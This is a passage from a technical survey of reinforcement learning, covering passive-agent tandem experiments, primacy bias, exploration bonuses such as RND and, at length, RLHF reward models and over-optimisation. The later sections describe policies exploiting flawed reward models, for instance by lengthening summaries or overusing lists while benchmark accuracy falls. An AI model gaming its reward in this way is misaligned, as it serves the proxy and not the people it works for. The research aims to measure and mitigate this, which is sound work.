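The actions in the data mattered much more. The passive agent came closer to the active agent's performance when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself, where the previous action was sometimes repeated in place of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. The most direct remedy was to train the passive agent partly on its own play. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the transitions in its training batches were its own, and vanished when half were.

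The network's tendency to extrapolate also contributed. If the two agents shared every layer except the last, and only that layer trained passively, the passive agent did as well as the active one. On small control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. (The paper's appendix describes both relationships the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

In a variant called the forked tandem, the researchers trained an agent, froze its policy, and trained an exact copy on the data that the frozen policy went on to generate. The copy started with good estimates, and its initial policy was the same as the frozen one, yet its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the targets were the actual sums of later rewards, with no bootstrapping. In that test, the copy's prediction error on the recorded data fell while its play got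 worse, because its estimates drifted for actions that the frozen policy rarely took.

In the reward-seeking example with ten cells, self-selection made the recorded errors lower than the errors across the population. Here, the same skew improves the estimates that determine the agent's next choice. An agent that acts on an overestimate collects the data that can correct it, whereas another agent's data may not contain that action.

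Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless the algorithm has strong safeguards. But dataset size may matter a great deal. They contrast their results with earlier successes in learning from fixed data, in which agents had all 200 million transitions of a training run instead of a buffer of one million.

### Damage from early data

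Fresh data can correct a value estimate only if the network can still learn from it. Igl and colleagues first examined this with image classifiers, where changes in the network could not affect which data it received. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data. They altered the training set at the start and gradually removed the alteration over the first 1,000 passes, so every network had the full, correct data for the last 1,500.

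| Early training data | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn after every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small but growing set of images | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The growing dataset is the closest to what an agent collects, and it did the most harm. Training error hardly revealed the damage.

Igl and colleagues propose that a network reuses features it has already learned if they are good enough for the new data, even if better ones exist. They also trained networks on altered data and then on the correct data. Early features that were nearly useless for the final task did little harm, but moderately useful ones clearly reduced the final test accuracy. A new network trained to copy the damaged network's outputs on the training images recovered the lost accuracy, so the loss came from the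 damaged network's features rather than from those outputs.

Their remedy for agents, ITER, periodically trains a new network to imitate the current one, then replaces the current network with the new one. ITER raised the average test score on six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that trains agents on 500 levels and tests them on unseen ones. In the game Climber, it raised the test score without improving the training score, which fits the explanation that ITER repairs features.

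In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in agents. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In their most extreme test, an agent learning to control a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions and trained on them for 100,000 updates. It then resumed normal training but had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

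A milder version used nine updates per step. That agent also performed poorly, but a new agent with fresh weights learned quickly when given its replay buffer. The failing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could no longer learn from them.

The researchers therefore reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals but kept the replay buffer. The table gives the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Atari scores are relative to human performance, and each figure comes from the best settings found for that method.

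| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 | 31% |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | 569 | 762 | 34% |

The SAC result is the least certain, because its 95% intervals with and without resets overlap. Resets helped most at high replay ratios and more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. Emptying the buffer along with the resets was very harmful, which fits the earlier point that old data remain valid when only the learner's choices have changed.

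These experiments also show a limit to self-correction. In some runs, an agent's value estimates became far too high and stayed there for hundreds of thousands of updates, even though the agent kept acting and collecting data. In another run, the agent reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but did not improve. Resets solved both problems.

These studies measured scores, test errors and predicted values, but none tested uncertainty estimates. In the tandem experiments, the worst errors were on actions that were rare in the data. Several networks might disagree about those actions, which would be a useful warning. But networks that have overfitted the same early data could all make the same mistake, and then their predictions would agree despite being wrong. It is also untested whether a reset that improves a value estimate makes the stated uncertainty more accurate.

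### Loss of plasticity

Many researchers now treat primacy bias as part of a broader problem called loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause is unknown, so researchers often have to infer the loss from poor performance. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new data from those that fit it but generalise badly, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The paper links the problem partly to growing weights, which make each update smaller relative to the weights, and shows that raising the learning rate again can restore useful feature learning.

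*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposed a theory with two causal mechanisms and a remedy, Sample Weight Decay, which improved stability and performance in its experiments. Other work suggests that the best remedy depends on the task. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three robot control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the agent's observations became noisier. At every level of observation noise, resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalisation, another common remedy. In the most difficult settings, unstable temporal-difference learning was a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity.

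In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that explore by adding random variation to continuous actions such as motor commands. The size of that variation significantly affected how much plasticity the networks lost. This exploration setting therefore influences both the data an agent collects and its network's ability to learn from them.

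### Ensembles that choose and share data

An ε-greedy agent explores by taking isolated random actions, so it rarely follows a consistent course over many steps. If a reward lies 20 steps to the right and the agent chooses left or right at random, it walks straight there about once in a million attempts. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) proposed exploring with several value estimates instead.

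*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes bootstrapped DQN, which gives a network several outputs, called heads, each with its own starting weights, Q estimate and targets. The algorithm can also assign each head a different random subset of the data. It picks one head at the start of an episode and takes the actions with the highest estimated value under that head until the episode ends. The heads' estimates should differ most for actions with little data, so the algorithm tries different plans involving those actions when it follows different heads. The method resembles Thompson sampling, with one draw per episode instead of one per pull.

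Osband and colleagues reported faster learning and better scores in most Atari games, but later researchers questioned the reason for these gains. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ten separate value networks that took turns acting and shared one replay buffer. Each network generated about 10% of the data and learned from all of it. In most of 55 Atari games, an individual network played worse than a single agent trained alone on the same amount of data.

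Majority voting among the ten networks often compensated for their weaker individual performance. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, the ensemble's individual members did significantly worse than that agent. Most of the benefit in those games came from voting at test time, which has little to do with exploration.

Lin and colleagues used a tandem experiment to find the cause. They trained two agents on the same batches but let one play only 10% of the episodes. That agent fell behind its partner by about as much as the ensemble members fell behind the single agent, and the gaps tended to be large in the same games. This is compatible with the earlier tandem experiment, in which giving the passive agent a similar share of its own data did not fully close the gap.

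The ensemble members did even better than the agent that played 10% of the episodes, although more of their data probably came from unfamiliar policies. Lin and colleagues infer that the ensemble's wider coverage of states and actions helps. Varied data therefore help an ensemble, but its members are also hurt by data that do not suit them.

Larger buffers reduced the problem in some robot tasks but largely failed to in four Atari games. Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual networks but made them more alike, so voting helped less. Training each network to predict the other networks' values as an extra task worked better. It improved the individual networks, and combining them by voting or averaging outperformed both the single agent and the ordinary ensemble.

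Disagreement between networks is useful as an uncertainty estimate only if the networks can differ, but when their policies differ, each network has less data about its own choices. Lin and colleagues measured how much the networks' votes differed but did not test whether larger differences went with larger errors. Reset Deep Ensembles, a method that *AltNet* describes, resets one network of an ensemble at a time. A newly reset network could disagree with the others simply because it has had less training, and anyone who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would have to allow for that.

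### A bonus for unfamiliar states

Another approach rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The earliest bonuses depended on visit counts, for example 1/√n after n visits to a state, but an agent that sees a game through its screen rarely sees exactly the same image twice. An alternative is to train a network to predict what happens next and use its error as the bonus. Like the output of the learned error predictor in CartPole, this bonus is a form of error estimate, but it can stay high when the outcome is random. In the "noisy TV" problem, such an agent keeps watching a screen of random static because it can never predict the next image.

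Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the network has to predict. Random network distillation (RND) starts with a target network f whose random weights never change. (It is unrelated to the target network in Double DQN.) A second network, the predictor g, learns to reproduce its output on the observations x that the agent collects. The bonus is

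‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

The target always gives the same output for a given observation, and a predictor of the same kind can in principle match it. The predictor's error therefore comes from too little data and imperfect training, not from noise or misspecification. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers trained the predictor mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as they added examples of that digit.

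They compared RND with a standard algorithm without a bonus and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, on six Atari games where rewards are hard to find:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-observation bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
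| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, but none of the methods found a positive reward in Pitfall!. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action, so the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it through the door and kept earning a bonus for that uncertainty.

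### Fading bonuses and changing rewards

The RND predictor trains on states the agent has visited, so the bonus falls as those states become familiar. This encourages the agent to explore elsewhere, but a low bonus doesn't mean the agent has learned what lies beyond a familiar state. For example, if an agent without a key visited a locked door 100 times, a count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, would fall from 1 to 0.1, even though the agent had learned nothing about the room behind the door.

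Burda and colleagues observed a related failure in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The agent needs two keys for the last two doors to complete the level, so it must leave two easier doors closed despite the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small, and agents rarely found this strategy. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearing bonus as one of RND's two serious drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to the random network's initialisation.

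A bonus can also last too long. After collecting all the rewards they could reliably get, RND agents often kept playing near dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the training data.

The fading bonus also makes the reward non-stationary. The games' own rewards follow fixed rules, but the bonus for a state changes with every update of the predictor, so a replay buffer that stored bonuses would contain outdated ones. The bonus averages 0.186 over the 100 visits to the locked door, so a network trained on all the stored values would learn nearly twice the current bonus of 0.1. Conflicting records of one input caused the same problem for DEUP's error predictor.

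Burda and colleagues used an algorithm that trains on recent data, which limits this problem. They also gave the value network separate outputs for the game's rewards and the bonus. Contrary to their expectations, separate outputs did not help when both kinds of reward were counted only until the end of an episode. However, they allowed the agent to count bonuses beyond "game over", which led it to explore more rooms. When they ran more copies of the game at once, they kept the predictor's batches the same size so that the bonus would not fade faster. How quickly a state becomes "familiar" therefore depends partly on the designer's choices.

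### RND and other bonuses in 2025 and 2026

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that RND's error corresponds to the disagreement within an ensemble. If the predictor has K outputs, half the average squared error across them has the same distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks. They also designed a target for which the errors match the uncertainty of exact Bayesian inference.

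The proof assumes infinitely wide networks that have finished training on a fixed dataset. An agent's predictor is finite and trains on data that change with the policy, so the result does not guarantee that its bonus remains a good uncertainty estimate during learning. Even under the proof's assumptions, the variance depends only on the training inputs and not on their labels, as with a fixed-kernel Gaussian process. The RND error therefore cannot be used to detect that a value network has learned the wrong values for familiar states.

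Other researchers have changed how the bonus fades. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent and its decline easier to analyse. The analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may be false for similar states. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) compares episodic bonuses, which reset novelty at the start of every episode. These bonuses can reward a state that the agent has visited in many earlier episodes, so they do not fade permanently, but they no longer measure what the agent has learned over its lifetime.

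*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which a bonus rewards the wrong behaviour. An agent can inspect its environment or keep a random display running. The display produces more distinct observations than inspection, so over a long enough period it earns a larger count-based bonus, although it provides no information about the environment. Some prediction-based bonuses keep rewarding the display's randomness even when the agent already knows its probabilities.

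*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that persists can also change which policy is best. If a task pays 1 and a detour pays nothing but has a bonus of 2, the agent will prefer the detour until its bonus falls below 1. A bonus that shrinks as 2/√n, where n is the number of visits, reaches 1 after four visits and falls below it after five. If the bonus never shrinks, the agent will always prefer the detour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a correction that rewrites certain bonuses as differences in a "potential" assigned to each state. These differences largely cancel along any path, so the bonus can guide the search without changing the best policy. The correction does not make the bonus a more accurate measure of uncertainty.

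## Reward models trained on a language model's own outputs

A chatbot's answers don't come with a score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a neural network called a reward model to provide one. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. RLHF trains the chatbot's language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The first comparisons usually involve answers from an early version of the policy. As training changes what the policy writes, the reward model has to score answers that look less and less like the ones it learned from.

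### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. These choices can come from people or from another language model.

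The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ initial policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the initial one. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is under the new policy as under the initial one. If each of these answers had become 20 times as likely, the divergence would be ln 20, or 3.0. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

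Both methods favour answers that the reward model overestimates, as in the optimiser's curse, and both move towards answers for which it has few labels. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that reward models become miscalibrated at high rewards because they are trained on the initial model's answers, most of which deserve low rewards. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem as covariate shift under misspecification. Even unlimited labels for the initial model's answers might therefore leave a reward model wrong about the new ones.

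### Where the true reward peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the size of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10% and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

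The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is reward model over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward over the initial policy closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

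The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and the gain is 1.25. If β doubles to 0.4, the peak moves to d = 1.25, or about 12 samples, and the gain halves. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

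Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

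The optimiser's curse alone would not make the gold score peak and then fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting harder on the proxy would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score predicted. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were better at every length in that data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where extra words help.

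The problem persists without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

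### Five reward models with the same mistake

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement could be a sign of over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a similar setup with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They then optimised the policy against the lowest of the five scores, their mean, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance.

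With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the two cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy, and 70–75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to keep the gold score from declining, while a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the final gold score considerably.

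Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preferences. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five language models they had pretrained from scratch. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. The reward models' rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning progressed.

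Reward model ensembles worked best when their members differed in pretraining. In a summarisation task using best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the largest of these ensembles beat the initial policy's in 90% of comparisons, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Even so, the policies produced answers that every ensemble member overrated. About 8% of chatbot answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the trained policies' answers. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual consistency.

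Reward models trained on the same data can make the same errors because they learn the same pattern and extend it in the same way. In an invented example, a summary's true reward rises by 0.01 per word up to 150 words and then falls by 0.01 per word, but the labelled summaries are all shorter than 150 words. Five linear reward models learn slopes between 0.009 and 0.011. For a 300-word summary, they predict rewards from 2.7 to 3.3, although the true reward is 0. The predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and even the lowest is well above 1.5, the highest true reward at any length. None of the cautious rules would prevent the policy from writing 300 words.

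The two studies therefore support using an ensemble to remove errors that come from a member's starting weights or its handling of noisy labels, but an ensemble cannot reveal errors that the training data lead all its members to make. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three output layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. This design needs much less computation but does not correct errors in the shared network.

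An evaluator can also share a reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they replaced a judge trained on the same preferences with one that had not been trained on them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. Eisenstein and colleagues are similarly concerned that this test may have understated over-optimisation, because the two models shared the same pretraining.

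### Fresh labels on the current policy's answers

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week, then had paid workers converse with the new policies and compare their answers. The new data contained many more high-quality answers than the original data. The workers preferred the resulting models to those trained on the original data alone, and experiments that held the amount of data fixed supported this result.

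Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using k stages instead of one gains βd ln k. Four stages gain 1.4βd, and doubling that gain takes sixteen. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across stages, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The shortfall from ordinary noise remains, because new labels bring new noise for the policy to exploit.

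Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, took retraining much further. They updated both the reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 comparisons. A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated the people. The researchers compared four ways to collect labels:

| Method | Source of the answers | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|
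| Offline | Initial policy | Random |
| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | Policy updated every 64 comparisons | Random, from 16 answers |
| Information-directed | Policy updated every 64 comparisons | The pair on whose outcome an ensemble disagrees most |

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's performance with 200,000. The paper also projects that a million comparisons would match a billion, a thousandfold reduction. That projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the data used in the experiment, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold result.

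The performance of earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of updates, even though they kept receiving newly labeled comparisons. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which reinforces the sampled answers slightly more than the reward model's scores alone would.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The tenfold saving reflects both fresh answers and chosen pairs, since the offline method has neither. An earlier experiment better isolates the effect of choosing pairs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) kept the language model fixed and had it write 100 candidate answers to each prompt. An ensemble of ten small networks on top of the language model estimated the rewards, and the learner chose two of the 100 answers for comparison. To measure performance, the researchers had the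 reward model pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt.

Their best rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two members of the ensemble at random and selects each one's favourite answer. With about 3,000 labels, it matched the performance that random selection reached with 30,000. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting answers already known to be poor. Another rule favoured high predicted rewards without using uncertainty. In one example it settled on the worse of two answers and did not recover, much like a greedy bandit algorithm that abandons an arm.

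Asghari and colleagues nevertheless used the most-uncertain-pair rule in 2026 with good results, possibly because their candidates came from a policy that was improving, so fewer of them were poor. The paper does not report a comparison with double Thompson sampling that would test this.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached the opposite conclusion about active selection. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, in which an automated judge compares the current policy's answers and the policy trains directly on the results. Their active method selected the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is based on how much more likely each answer had become since the start of training.

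Active selection produced little or no consistent improvement in win rates over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. With a strong reward model as the judge, both methods won 50–60% of comparisons with the initial policy. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are already so informative that a random sample is enough.

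The experiment also confirms that over-optimisation persists with fresh labels. With a weak judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Collecting more labels could not correct the judge's errors because the new labels contained the same errors.

Active selection did have one benefit, although the paper's abstract gives it little emphasis. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, using a safety-specific judge, its benchmark accuracy changed by an average of −9.6 points (standard deviation 15.9) under random selection, where some runs collapsed, and by +0.1 points (standard deviation 0.4) under active selection. The difference was much smaller for the two stronger models in that test.

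These results do not refute the savings that Asghari and colleagues found, because the two selection rules are nearly opposites. One selects pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, where the policy already strongly favours one answer, whereas the ensemble rule selects pairs whose outcome is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues also used a separate reward model and report that their attempts without one were not competitive. But the results of Oh and colleagues show that a large saving over offline training is evidence for active selection only if the method also outperforms training on random pairs from the current policy.

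Researchers have proposed many other rules. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs with nearly equal rewards and proves a limit on the number of labels required. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information about the difference in reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer is chosen. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 0.9. But near-ties are useless if the answers are interchangeable. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the ensemble rule ranked the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." last and gave priority to the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

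*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) compares the current best answer with either another strong candidate or the candidate whose chance of beating it is most uncertain, and an adjustable setting balances the two options. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses upper confidence bounds on the probability that one answer beats another. All such rules depend on good uncertainty estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that many methods based on optimal experimental design use local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

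A related method, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), uses the uncertainty estimate to improve the rewards. It sends uncertain pairs to a more capable language model and immediately uses the verdicts to train the policy. It does not add them to the reward model's training data, so the reward model does not improve. If the method measured uncertainty by disagreement, it would miss the 300-word summaries in the example above, because the five reward models largely agree about them.

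### Calibration while the policy changes

When an answer is either correct or incorrect, the reward can be a probability of correctness, which researchers can check directly. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on software-engineering agents, shows that any gap between this probability and the success rate multiplies the policy's training signal, so miscalibration affects what the policy learns. A reward model calibrated on the initial policy's answers may not stay calibrated as the policy changes.

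*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured calibration on the policy's own answers as they changed during training. A language model judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these estimates with an answer key the judge had not seen. Each run lasted 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. A correct answer had a 95.6% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one.

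This is evidence that calibration need not deteriorate as a policy moves. But an average can hide the errors that matter most for optimisation. If the judge scored 95 answers 0.1 too low and five answers 0.9 too high, the average gap would be −0.05, within the reported range, and training would still favour the five overrated answers. As the policy produced more of them, the gap would probably have risen, but in these runs it did not. It is unknown whether the gap would stay flat over a much longer run, or for qualities such as helpfulness that have no answer key.

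*C-GRPO* (2026) recalculates its calibration thresholds at regular intervals instead of assuming they stay accurate. It derives a bound under which their error grows with the square root of the interval, so waiting four times as long would double the error and require a quarter as many recalibrations. The derivation assumes a KL penalty and simplified training dynamics in which KL divergence grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Gao and colleagues observed roughly quadratic growth without a penalty. At that rate, waiting four times as long would quadruple the threshold error, if the error grows with the square root of the KL divergence as the bound implies.

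Several methods from 2026 update the reward model during training, but they differ in whether they use new information from people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to score written critiques. At every iteration, it updates this model on examples with human feedback, then uses it to score the remaining examples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal activations, which change as the policy changes, rather like the features DEUP's error predictor uses to track a model through retraining. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses a self-supervised objective to improve the reward model on groups of answers from the current policy.

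Updates without new human judgements can make a reward model more consistent on the current policy's answers, but it is not obvious how they could correct an error about what people prefer, such as treating longer summaries as always better. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

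### Answers the policy no longer writes

As in the earlier cases, new labels correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the reward model underrates a style of answer, the policy stops producing that style, so new comparisons rarely include it.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly evidence of a reward model's error can disappear. Suppose 20% of the initial policy's answers are brief, and people like them as much as the others, but the reward model scores them 1 point too low. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/λ). With a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.2, the share of brief answers falls to 0.17%. A new batch of 10,000 comparisons, with two answers each, would then contain about 34 brief answers instead of 4,000. With λ = 0.1, it would probably contain none.

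Choosing pairs by uncertainty does not solve this if the candidates all come from the current policy, as in the 2026 experiments described above, because the ensemble can only select from answers the policy has generated. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided the problem in part by drawing all candidates from a fixed language model. However, their learner trained only on its latest 3,200 comparisons, so after 40,000 it had discarded the oldest 92% of its labels.

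The periodic method in Asghari and colleagues fits each new reward model to all the comparisons so far and restarts the policy from its initial weights. The restarted policy can then return to abandoned styles if the new reward model scores them higher. The online method updates the existing networks instead, because repeated training from scratch takes too much computation.

Neither a high win rate nor good calibration on current answers would reveal that the reward model is wrong about brief answers. A developer could reserve some comparisons for answers from the initial policy. In the example, reserving 5% of the 10,000 comparisons would supply about 200 brief answers but leave 500 fewer labels for the answers the policy now writes.
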